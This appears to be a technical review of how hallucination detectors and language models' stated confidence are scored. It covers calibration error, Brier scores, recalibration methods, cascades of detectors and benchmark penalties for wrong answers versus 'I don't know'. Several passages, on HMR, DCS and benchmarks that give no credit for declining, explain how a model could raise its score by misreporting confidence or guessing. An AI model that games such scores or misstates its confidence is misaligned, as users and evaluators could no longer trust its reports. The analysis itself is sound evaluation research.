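HMR is not a proper score. A gives every verdict a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of its verdicts are right, so 0.8 is the correct value to report. R_U is then 0.8, R_O is 0.2, and HMR is 0.32. If A reported 0.5 for every verdict instead, both rewards would be 0.5 and HMR would rise to 0.50. The Brier score would get worse, from 0.16 to 0.25.

This doesn't contradict the axioms, which concern changes to verdicts already known to be right or wrong. A detector that could tell right verdicts from wrong ones would correct its errors. A can't tell them apart, so it must lower its confidence in all ten verdicts or none. The two rewards are averages of the improper linear score, one over right answers and one over wrong answers. A's two errors therefore count as much as its eight correct verdicts, and lowering its confidence gains more on the errors than it loses on the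 correct verdicts.

For any detector that makes both kinds of verdict with a constant confidence c, HMR is 2c(1 − c), whatever its accuracy. The best choice is always 0.5. The resulting ranking of the detectors is hard to defend:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMR (higher is better) | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.196 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

C scores better than A despite having no information. D ranks first on both scores, but it could also raise its HMR from 0.54 to 0.62 by reporting 0.5 where the correct value is 0.6.

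Sakai recommends HMR where its axioms make sense and doesn't claim that it should replace other measures everywhere. *Evaluating the Modesty of RAG Systems at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task*, by Sakai, Tao and colleagues, describes a shared evaluation that already uses it. Teams build systems that answer questions about films from retrieved documents and state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. R2C2 reports accuracy separately, which would expose a system like C. But a team whose system is right 80% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are wrong would still get a better confidence score by stating 50 than by stating 80.

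*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) applies HMR to language models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. In its worked example, a judge gets three of five labels right and has an R_O of 0.425 and an R_U of 0.633, which gives an HMR of 0.508. A judge that gave the same labels but stated 50% confidence every time would score 0.500.

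## Do the most accurate detectors also have the best calibration?

The most accurate detectors often don't have the best calibration. In two 2026 comparisons of six detectors each, the detector that best separated hallucinated outputs from sound ones ranked only fourth or fifth on calibration error. But greater accuracy doesn't cause poor calibration, since some detectors do badly on both. The dataset affects calibration error more than the choice of detector does, and when a detector's scores aren't probabilities, calibration error mostly reflects an arbitrary choice of scale.

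### Six judges and five types of hallucination

Liu and colleagues made the more detailed comparison, running six judges on 9,852 items from six datasets. Five are decision models: Jev, d1 from Liquid AI, clef from Cloudflare, pplx from Perplexity and gpt-6-luna from OpenAI. The sixth, gpt-6-sol, is the general-purpose model that writes down its own probabilities. Each type of hallucination is a separate yes/no task, so a factual error doesn't count against a response on the instruction-following task.

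| Judge | Balanced accuracy, average of the five types | ECE | Share of errors made at a confidence of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 80.5% | 0.157 | 69% |
| pplx | 77.2% | 0.083–0.136 | 10–30% |
| Jev | 73.8% | 0.083–0.136 | 10–30% |
| gpt-6-luna | 69.1% | 0.187 | 47% |
| clef | 67.5% | 0.083–0.136 | 10% |
| d1 | 67.0% | 0.083–0.136 | 10–30% |

(Where the table gives a range, it covers several models together.)

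gpt-6-sol has the highest balanced accuracy on factual contradictions, logical contradictions and violated instructions. It is just behind gpt-6-luna on fabrications and level with pplx and Jev on whether a response fits a supplied context. Yet only gpt-6-luna has a higher calibration error. There is no simple trade-off, though. pplx is more accurate than gpt-6-luna and also better calibrated.

The last column depends on how often a judge's confidence is high. 88% of gpt-6-sol's verdicts have a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 25% of clef's. These averages imply that gpt-6-sol is wrong about 3.3 times as often below 0.9 as above it, and clef about 3 times as often, so a threshold of 0.9 separates correct verdicts from wrong ones about equally well for both. A team that accepted every verdict at 0.9 or above would accept most of gpt-6-sol's errors and few of clef's, but would have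 to review three quarters of clef's verdicts.

The choice of accuracy metric also affects the comparison. On the supplied-context task, pplx and gpt-6-sol both have a balanced accuracy of about 83%, but pplx misses 31.5% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 3.2% of sound ones, while gpt-6-sol misses 5.9% and wrongly flags 28.8%. Because only 35% of the responses contain a hallucination, pplx has an ordinary accuracy (the share of all responses classified correctly) of about 87%, compared with 79% for gpt-6-sol. ECE compares confidence with ordinary accuracy, so gpt-6-sol's many false alarms raise its calibration error without lowering its balanced accuracy below pplx's. pplx also has higher ordinary accuracy than gpt-6-sol on both kinds of factual error.

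Liu and colleagues also caution that the confidence values are not fully comparable, because the decision models return label probabilities while gpt-6-sol writes its estimate as text. They used one prompt design per task, so a different prompt might have produced less extreme confidence values from gpt-6-sol.

### Harder tasks, more overconfidence

Accuracy and calibration are more closely related across tasks than across judges. The next table averages the five decision models' results for each type of hallucination. The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, and the last column shows how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

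| Type of hallucination | Balanced accuracy | Overconfidence gap | ECE | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | 77.0% | 0.08 | 0.134 | 0.75 |
| Conflict with supplied context | 74.7% | 0.07 | 0.093 | 0.74 |
| Factual contradiction | 74.3% | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.70 |
| Logical contradiction | 65.8% | 0.13 | 0.136 | 0.70 |
| Violated instruction | 62.8% | 0.14 | 0.145 | 0.64 |

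The two types with the lowest accuracy have the largest overconfidence gaps. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in models' confidence when answering questions, and called it the hard-easy effect after a similar finding about people. When a task gets harder, confidence falls less than accuracy, so the gap between them grows. Fabrication is a partial exception because it has the highest accuracy but an ECE almost as high as that of logical contradictions.

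This helps explain why the dataset accounts for 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence and the model for only 15%. The remaining 27% comes from particular combinations of dataset and model, such as gpt-6-luna's gap of 31 points on the supplied-context task. These percentages are rough because they are based on only five models and a handful of datasets, and they don't include gpt-6-sol.

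The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy on different tasks. Liu and colleagues modeled how accuracy depends on confidence and found that the relationship changed with the type of hallucination for all five decision models, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. A user who learns how often Jev is right at 0.9 confidence on factual errors therefore can't assume the same rate on violated instructions.

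### Using confidence in a cascade

Liu and colleagues also used low confidence to decide which items need a second opinion, in a cascade made only of decision models. For each type of hallucination, they took the three with the highest balanced accuracy and ran them in order:

1. The strongest model judges every item and keeps the verdicts it is most confident in.
2. It passes a fixed share of items, those with the lowest confidence, to the second model.
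3. The second model passes on its own least confident share, and the third model decides whatever reaches it.

The researchers tried passing on 0% to 50% of items at each of the two steps, which makes 36 combinations. On factual contradictions, the best cascade had pplx pass 30% of items to gpt-6-luna, which passed about a tenth of those to Jev. That comes to an average of 1.33 calls per item. Each step passes on a fixed share, so the method needs only the order of the confidence values. They chose this design because a single confidence threshold would have passed on very different shares for different models.

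| Type of hallucination | Best single decision model | Best cascade | Cascade with shares chosen on other items | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| Factual fabrication | 82.7% | 84.6% | 84.4% | 82.0% |
| Conflict with supplied context | 82.7% | 84.6% | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Logical contradiction | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Violated instruction | 71.1% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 78.9% |

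On the first three types, the cascade beats its strongest member by 1.9 to 3.3 points and matches or beats gpt-6-sol at 1.2–3.3% of the cost. Part of the gain comes from choosing the best of 36 combinations on the same items used to measure the result. When the researchers chose the shares on four fifths of the items and tested them on the rest, the cascade still beat its strongest member on these three types, but its lead over gpt-6-sol was no longer statistically significant. They still picked the models and their order using all the items, so this estimate may also be slightly optimistic.

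On logical contradictions, every cascade that passed items on did worse than pplx alone. The decision models tend to make the same mistakes on this type. When pplx was compared with each of the other decision models, both models were wrong on 51–57% of the items that at least one of them got wrong. Passing an item to another model helps little if that model repeats the error, however well the confidence score identifies doubtful items. Majority voting did worse than the cascade on all five types because two weaker models can outvote the strongest one even when its confidence is high.

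### A low calibration error from an uninformative score

Cherif compared six detectors on 600 responses from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 science, 50 general and 50 commonsense questions.

| Detector | AUROC | ECE | Did Cherif reverse the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation (the model rates its own claims) | 0.688 | 0.390 | No |
| Self-consistency (agreement among five responses) | 0.638 | 0.372 | No |
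| Entailment model | 0.584 | 0.368 | No |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 | 0.083 | Yes |
| Language model as judge | 0.510 | 0.392 | Yes |
| Retrieval and verification | 0.454 | 0.510 | Yes |

The four detectors with the highest AUROC rank in reverse order on ECE. Semantic entropy has by far the lowest calibration error, but its AUROC of 0.527 is close to chance. Cherif concludes, on weak evidence, that semantic entropy's probabilities may be more useful for decisions than those of self-evaluation.

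The last column shows that three detectors were reversed, tending to give higher scores to correct responses than to hallucinated ones. For semantic entropy, Cherif attributes this to small models repeating the same misconception when they are wrong and varying their wording when they are right. The fix was to subtract each of these scores from 1, which requires labels to determine whether a score is reversed.

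Reversing the scores changes calibration, although Cherif writes that it has no effect. If 60% of the outputs that a detector scores at 0.9 contain a hallucination, the gap between the score and the hallucination rate is 0.3. Reversal changes the score to 0.1 and the gap to 0.5. The retrieval detector seems to have been affected in a similar way. Its raw scores were close to 0.94 for every response, and about 56.5% of the responses contained a hallucination, so the raw ECE should be about 0.37. Reversed scores of about 0.06 give an ECE of about 0.50, close to the published 0.510. The paper gives no ECE for the unreversed scores, so the effect on semantic entropy is unknown.

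Pooling three kinds of question can also hide large calibration errors on each kind. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average score and the overall hallucination rate, so an ECE of 0.083 means that semantic entropy's average score was within 0.083 of the overall rate of 0.565. A detector whose scores stay near that rate and barely separate the responses is much like detector C. The hallucination rate was 93% on the science questions, 74% on the general questions and 2.5% on the commonsense questions. If the score averages around 0.565 on all three, it is about 54 points too high on the commonsense questions and 37 points too low on the science questions.

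These rates differ so much that knowing the kind of question is more useful than any of the detectors. A rule that ignores the responses and assigns a probability of 0.93, 0.74 or 0.025 according to the kind of question would have an AUROC of 0.91 and an ECE of 0 on the pooled data, while the best detector had an AUROC of 0.688. A pooled AUROC or ECE on a collection like this can therefore have little to do with whether a detector finds hallucinations in individual responses.

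### Calibration on HaluEval without a measure of accuracy

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how likely each of 1,790 ready-made answers from HaluEval was to be correct. Of these answers, 52% were correct. The prompt told each model that it had already given the answer.

OpenAI's o3 had the lowest ECE, 0.02, with an average confidence of 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest, 0.45, with an average confidence of 96%. Claude Haiku 3 and GPT-4o followed at 0.37 and 0.24, and the other seven models ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.08, so it was better calibrated than the newer Sonnet 4.

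The study doesn't report how well any model separated the hallucinated answers from the correct ones. Stating 52% every time would have given an even lower ECE than o3's, so o3's ECE doesn't show whether the model recognised any hallucinations.

Claude Sonnet 4 was poorly calibrated and, with a cut-off of 50%, would also have detected few hallucinations, because it was nearly always sure an answer was right. Its average confidence was only 4.3 points short of 100%. An answer with a confidence below 50% falls short by more than 50 points, so at most 8.6% of answers can have been below that level. About 48% of the answers were hallucinated, so Claude Sonnet 4 would have missed at least 82% of the hallucinations.

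o3's result also doesn't carry over to other data. On SciQ, a set of science questions that the models answered themselves, o3 had the highest ECE of the 11 because it was too cautious.

A detector's calibration can also look good because the test is easy. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, built a detector for software packages that a language model has invented. It looks up each package name in a public registry and returns a probability. On 1,734 pieces of code, it had an ECE of 0.016 and a Brier score of about 0.022. But the ECE covers only the imports that the detector flagged, so it doesn't measure overconfidence about the ones it cleared. The Brier score covers both, but close agreement is to be expected because the correct labels come from the same registry that the detector consults.

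### Scores that are not probabilities

Several of these calibration errors come from scores that were not designed as probabilities. Self-consistency in Cherif's study is 1 minus the average agreement between responses. Most of its values fell between 0.05 and 0.20, where 39–69% of responses contained a hallucination. A score of 0.1 means only that the responses mostly agreed, so users who read it as a 10% risk of hallucination would greatly underestimate the risk.

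The ECE of a score like this depends on how a researcher rescales it. Taking the square root of every value would turn 0.09 into 0.30 and 0.16 into 0.40. The order of the responses, and so the AUROC, would stay the same, but the scores would be much closer to the observed hallucination rates. A difference in ECE between self-consistency and a detector that states probabilities therefore reflects the choice of scale as well as the detectors' reliability.

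Cherif sorted all 600 responses into eight equal groups by self-consistency. In the group with the lowest self-consistency, 73% of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 36% in the group with the highest. Recalibration also uses labelled data to match scores to observed hallucination rates.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Platt scaling fits a straight line between the raw score s and the log-odds of a hallucination:

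log-odds of a hallucination = a + b × s.

If the detector already returns a probability, its log-odds usually replace s. The formula is then the same as the one that defines the calibration slope, and temperature scaling is the special case where a = 0. Platt scaling needs few labels because it fits only two numbers, but it works poorly if the true relationship isn't close to the formula's shape.

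Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of a hallucination never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled outputs by score and averages neighbours wherever the labels are out of order. Suppose six outputs, in order of rising score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means hallucinated. The third and fourth are out of order, so both get 0.5, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method can fit almost any rising relationship, but with few labels it can produce probabilities that are too extreme, as it does here by assigning exactly 0 and exactly 1 based on only two outputs each.

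Like temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Platt scaling can do little to improve discrimination. Isotonic regression changes the order of the outputs only by creating ties. Platt scaling changes the order only when a score ranks outputs in the wrong direction, in which case the fitted slope b is negative and reverses it. Fitting Platt scaling on separate labelled data would have corrected the reversed scores in Cherif's study without using the test labels.

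Multicalibration is stricter than overall calibration because it requires a detector's probabilities to be right within each of many groups, which may overlap. A detector that gives 0.565 to all of Cherif's responses, for example, can be calibrated overall but wrong on every topic. Valentin and colleagues formed groups automatically by clustering questions and responses with similar meanings. Their procedure finds the group with the largest calibration error, shifts the probabilities in that group, and repeats until every group's error is small.

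Multicalibration shifts each score by an amount that depends on the group as well as the score, so it can change the order of outputs and improve discrimination. If the groups were Cherif's three kinds of question, it would turn a constant score of 0.565 into 0.93, 0.74 and 0.025, and raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.91. The improvement would come entirely from knowing the kind of question, so it would disappear on a benchmark with only one kind.

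### Brier scores before and after

Valentin and colleagues measured how recalibration affects detectors based on Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. They fitted multicalibration on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The table gives Brier scores before and after recalibration.

| Detector | TriviaQA | HaluEval summaries | BIG-bench | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.247 → 0.182 | 0.385 → 0.198 | 0.363 → 0.207 | 0.074 → 0.073 |
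| Probability stated in words | 0.233 → 0.179 | 0.396 → 0.229 | 0.353 → 0.215 | 0.081 → 0.068 |
| Probability that the answer does not contradict the input | 0.253 → 0.180 | 0.405 → 0.201 | 0.360 → 0.238 | 0.058 → 0.063 |
| SelfCheckGPT with ten extra responses | 0.150 → 0.143 | – | – | – |

On the HaluEval summaries, about half of which contain a hallucination, a detector that gave every summary a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25. All three raw detectors did much worse than this, so taking their probabilities at face value was worse than assuming 0.5 for every summary. All three did better after recalibration, so their outputs contained useful information.

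Recalibration did little where the raw scores were already good. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against documents, it made one detector slightly worse, raising its Brier score from 0.058 to 0.063 and lowering its accuracy from 94.0% to 93.1%. Fitting a correction adds some error, which can outweigh the benefit when there is little to correct.

The largest improvement from recalibration in the study came from a detector that provides almost no information. It checks whether an answer contradicts itself, which short trivia answers rarely do. On TriviaQA, recalibration lowered its Brier score from 0.644 to 0.213 and raised its accuracy from 34% to 69%. But 69% is the share of answers that were correct, and always predicting that share would give a Brier score of 0.214. Recalibration had replaced a misleading score with the base rate. A large drop in the Brier score therefore reflects how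 bad the raw probabilities were, so a detector's informativeness should be judged by its score after recalibration.

### Does recalibration transfer?

These gains depend on labels from the same dataset, about 14,000 of them for TriviaQA.

Newer evidence suggests that far fewer labels can be enough. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that answer questions about medical images. They studied the models' confidence in their own answers, not a separate detector's verdicts, but the recalibration methods are the same. For open-ended questions, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of the mid-sized models' stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.035. With bins of equal size, the error after Platt scaling was 0.100, so the measured size of the remaining miscalibration depends on the bins.

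Recalibration hardly changed the AUROC. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 0.643 before, 0.643 after Platt scaling and 0.642 after isotonic regression. Byun and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.750 by adding a second signal to the formula, a hallucination score based on how much the model's answers change when the image changes slightly. Most of the combined method's benefit appeared with only 10 to 25 labelled examples, and it levelled off after 100 to 200.

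Byun and colleagues also fitted the combined method on each of their three datasets and tested it on the other two. They report that the choice of dataset made relatively little difference. This is encouraging, but all three datasets consist of questions about medical images, and two cover the same three kinds of scan. The result therefore doesn't show that a correction fitted on trivia would work on legal summaries.

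Other results suggest that a correction fitted on one kind of data often wouldn't work on another. In the decision-model study, the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy on each type of hallucination, so one correction can't fit them all. A fitted correction also reflects the base rate in the data used to fit it. If a team fits Platt scaling on Cherif's science questions, the corrected probabilities will probably be far too high on the commonsense questions unless the team also adjusts the intercept a.

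### Should a benchmark score raw or recalibrated probabilities?

The case for scoring raw probabilities is that many users who buy access to a detector have no labelled outputs with which to recalibrate it, so they will act on the number it returns. Providers of decision models describe that number as a probability or a calibrated score, and a benchmark can test this claim only by scoring the number unchanged. Recalibration would also hide B's overconfidence by giving it the same Brier score as A. If a benchmark recalibrated every detector before scoring it, developers would gain nothing by returning calibrated probabilities.

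The case for recalibrated probabilities is that they allow a fair comparison between detectors with different kinds of output. Without recalibration, a benchmark must either leave out semantic entropy and self-consistency or penalise them for using an arbitrary scale. Recalibration also takes few resources, and Byun and colleagues recommend it as the minimum standard for medical use. A hospital that will recalibrate any detector before using it needs to know which will be best afterwards, and ranking detectors by raw Brier score can mislead it. The TriviaQA detector that checks answers against the question had a worse Brier score than the one that checks whether they are correct before recalibration (0.253 against 0.247), but a slightly better one afterwards (0.180 against 0.182).

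In Siegert's decomposition, calibration error is the amount by which recalibration improves a score. For the detector that asks Mistral-7B whether a HaluEval summary is correct, recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.385 to 0.198, so the calibration error is 0.187, nearly half of the raw score. On separate test data, recalibration can make the score worse and the difference negative, as it did for one detector on FEVER.

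When a detector returns probabilities, the raw score is the fairer test of what its provider offers, but when it returns an entropy or an agreement rate, only the recalibrated score is meaningful. Recalibrated scores depend on the labels used for recalibration. Recalibrating on thousands of examples from the test dataset shows the best result a user could hope for, while recalibrating on a hundred examples from a different dataset gives a result closer to what a user with few labels would get.

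## How should a benchmark score a refusal to answer?

The detectors in earlier sections judge existing answers. Other benchmarks test whether a model hallucinates when it answers questions itself. Many of these don't ask for a probability, but a model can decline to answer, which gives some evidence of its confidence. The score for "I don't know" relative to the score for a wrong answer determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

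### Why guessing pays

Most question-answering benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that declining is never the best choice under this scoring, however unlikely the model is to be right. A model with probability c of being right earns c points on average by answering and 0 by declining. If it guesses 1,000 strangers' birthdays at random, it will earn about 2.7 points, with no penalty for the roughly 997 wrong answers.

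The same incentive affects rankings. If two models know the same things, but one declines to answer when it is unsure and the other guesses, the guesser ranks higher. Developers who train models to do well on such benchmarks train them to guess. The paper reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may still place a refusal below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

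The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but a review of scoring rules can't show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from this incentive.

### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering with confidence c is

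c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

This is above 0 when c/(1 − c) is greater than t/(1 − t), or equivalently when c is greater than t. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds t and decline otherwise.

| Confidence | Expected score at t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | Expected score at t = 0.75 (penalty 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

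*Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. A penalty of 2 sets the threshold at 2/3, so a model that was 70% sure would gain by answering even though it was instructed not to.

The threshold t works like the one for deciding when to check a detector's outputs. A t of 0.75 suits a user for whom releasing a hallucination is four times as bad as having to check an output, since that user should check any output with more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

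Exams have long used penalties like this, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The paper also suggests adding the penalty to established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. It recommends stating t in the instructions for each question. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers less often will do better under some penalties and one that answers more often will do better under others, but stating it makes the same policy best at every threshold. The paper calls this policy "behavioral calibration". A benchmark can test for it by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

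### The Omniscience Index

One widely reported benchmark already penalises errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer without search or other tools, and a second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is

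Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

where c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined answers. It runs from −100 to 100. The penalty for an error is 1, so the threshold is 0.5. A partially correct answer, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8, earns 0, the same as declining.

The prompt tells models that it is better to admit not knowing than to answer wrongly, but it doesn't state the penalty. A model that follows this advice by declining whenever it is less than 90% sure will lose points, because the index rewards answering at any confidence above 50%.

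When the benchmark launched, only three of 36 models scored above 0, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the threshold to 1/3. But the ranking may still be reasonable, because a model with a negative score gives more wrong answers than right ones. A user who loses as much from an error as they gain from a right answer would be better off without it.

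A model that refused every question would now score far below the best models. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, with 3,000 questions, and renamed the index the "Net Score". *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These scores aren't comparable with the original ones, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had made public, and added new ones.

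### The index is not the hallucination rate

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The denominator leaves out correct answers. The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right, and not among all questions or all the answers it gave. With accuracy A and hallucination rate H, both as fractions, the index equals 100 × [A − H(1 − A)]. This formula fills the gaps in the published figures for four models on the original version:

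| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 40% | 13 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

The Gemini figures come from VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, which reported that the model led the index at the time. It led despite a hallucination rate of 88% because it answered more questions correctly than its rivals. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the four models but scored below 0 because it answered so few correctly.

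A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0%, so a low rate doesn't require knowledge. An older version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, at 1%.

Press reports sometimes confuse Net Score with hallucination rate. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Gemini 4 Carbon the frontier model least likely to hallucinate because it had the highest Net Score. Its hallucination rate is 11%, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a rate of 4%.

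The rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 24 incorrectly, and declines 6. Its hallucination rate is 24/30, or 80%. If it then answers one of the 6 correctly, it makes no new errors and its Net Score rises from 46 to 47, but its hallucination rate rises to 24/29, or 83%.

Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, doesn't use the Net Score. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the extra correct answer in this example would lower the combined contribution of the two measures from 8.00 points to 7.96.

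### Scoring the whole distribution

A rule that looks only at the final answer can't distinguish a model that was torn between several wrong answers from one that nearly declined. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score for multiple-choice questions that uses the probability a model gives to every option, including an added "I don't know". With its default settings, the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

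DCS = (p_c − P_W) × (1 − p_idk),

where p_c is the probability of the correct answer, P_W is the total probability of the wrong answers, and p_idk is the probability of "I don't know". The score runs from −1 to 1, and putting all the probability on "I don't know" gives 0.

In the paper's main example, two models both assign a 40% probability to the correct answer. The first assigns 59% to the wrong answers combined and 1% to "I don't know", while the second assigns 21% to the wrong answers and 39% to "I don't know".

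- First model: (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.188
- Second model: (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.116

For both models the correct answer is the most probable option, so each would get 1 point under accuracy or under a rule that penalizes errors. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, DCS also equals p_c² − P_W². Moving probability from wrong answers to "I don't know" therefore always raises the score.

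Burns tested six small open models on 12 existing benchmarks. The table gives averages multiplied by 100, with ranks in brackets. In the middle column, a right answer scores +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1.

| Model | Accuracy | +1 / 0 / −1 | DCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen3 8B | 44.4 (1) | 10.2 (3) | −15.9 (5) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 37.8 (2) | 16.4 (1) | −7.9 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.0 (3) | 11.0 (2) | −11.9 (3) |
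| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 28.2 (4) | 6.8 (5) | −15.8 (4) |
| Llama TFree HAT 7B | 27.9 (5) | 7.0 (4) | −11.6 (2) |
| DialoGPT-Medium | 17.5 (6) | −14.8 (6) | −21.6 (6) |

The most accurate model falls to fifth on DCS, just behind fourth place. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, DialoGPT-Medium has by far the best DCS of the six models despite answering only 4.6% of the questions correctly. It is much smaller and older than the others, and it does well there mainly because it puts less probability on wrong answers.

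Some of these differences may come from the wording of the added option. Llama 3.1 8B chose "I do not know" for every question in COPA, an easy test of everyday cause and effect, so its accuracy was 0%. Its accuracy was 68% on MMLU, a much harder test of academic knowledge where the added option was a question mark. Burns attributes the zeros to the model not following the instructions. Either way, p_idk reflects more than how unsure a model is.

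### Is the Distributional Correctness Score proper?

DCS is not a proper scoring rule, so a model can raise its expected score by misreporting its confidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model correctly estimates a 70% chance that the first is right. If it reports 0.7 and 0.3, it scores 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40 when the first answer is right and −0.40 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.16. If it instead reports 1 and 0, its average rises to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40.

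The same thing happens with any number of options. If q is the true chance that the likeliest answer is right, the best expected score for a given p_idk is

(1 − p_idk)² × (2q − 1).

When q is above 0.5, this is highest with p_idk at 0 and all the probability on one answer. When q is below 0.5, it is highest with p_idk at 1. A model trained to maximise DCS would therefore report either complete certainty or complete ignorance, which would remove the extra information that DCS was designed to use and give the same score as the simple rule with a penalty of 1.

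Burns says DCS is intentionally not a proper score, because each question has one fixed answer, leaving no true frequency for a model to report, and because the aim is to reward trustworthy behaviour instead of calibrated probabilities. But calibration doesn't need a frequency for each question. We can take 100 answers that a model gives with 70% confidence and count how many are right. A score that rewards the model for stating 100% on all of them encourages the overconfidence it is meant to discourage. DCS is easier to defend as a description of models that weren't trained to maximise it.

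### What a single penalty leaves out

The rule with a fixed penalty doesn't reward misreporting, but each decision shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. With a penalty of 1, a model that is 51% sure of its answers and one that is 99% sure get the same score if they give the same answers. If 60% of those answers are right, the 99% model is badly overconfident but still earns an average of 0.2 points per answer. At t = 0.9, where the penalty is 9, it would keep answering and lose an average of 3 points per question, while the 51% model would decline to answer.

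Asking each question at several confidence thresholds gives more information about how sure the model is. A model that answers at 50% and 75% but declines at 90% is presumably between 75% and 90% sure. A benchmark can also average the results over all thresholds, as the next section explains.

Choosing the penalty is also a choice about whose needs the benchmark serves. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but considers this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. The leaders on version 1.1 show how much the choice can matter. The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and 22% wrong. Applying different penalties to the same answers gives:

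| | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 |

The two models swap ranks when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.5. Someone who will check every answer may prefer Claude Fable 5.1, and someone who will act on the answers without checking them should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. The last column may understate how well Claude Fable 5.1 can score, since it might have declined more often if told that each error would lose 3 points.

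## Can one score serve users for whom errors cost different amounts?

Any fixed penalty for wrong answers suits some users better than others, and the two leading models on AA-Omniscience swap places when the penalty changes. A benchmark can avoid choosing one penalty by averaging over many situations. The usual method averages over the share of answers a user accepts and ignores the scale of the confidence values. Two scores from 2026 average over error penalties instead.

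### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a user accepts a model's most confident answers and rejects the rest. Coverage is the share of answers the user accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average selective risk across all coverage levels, so lower is better.

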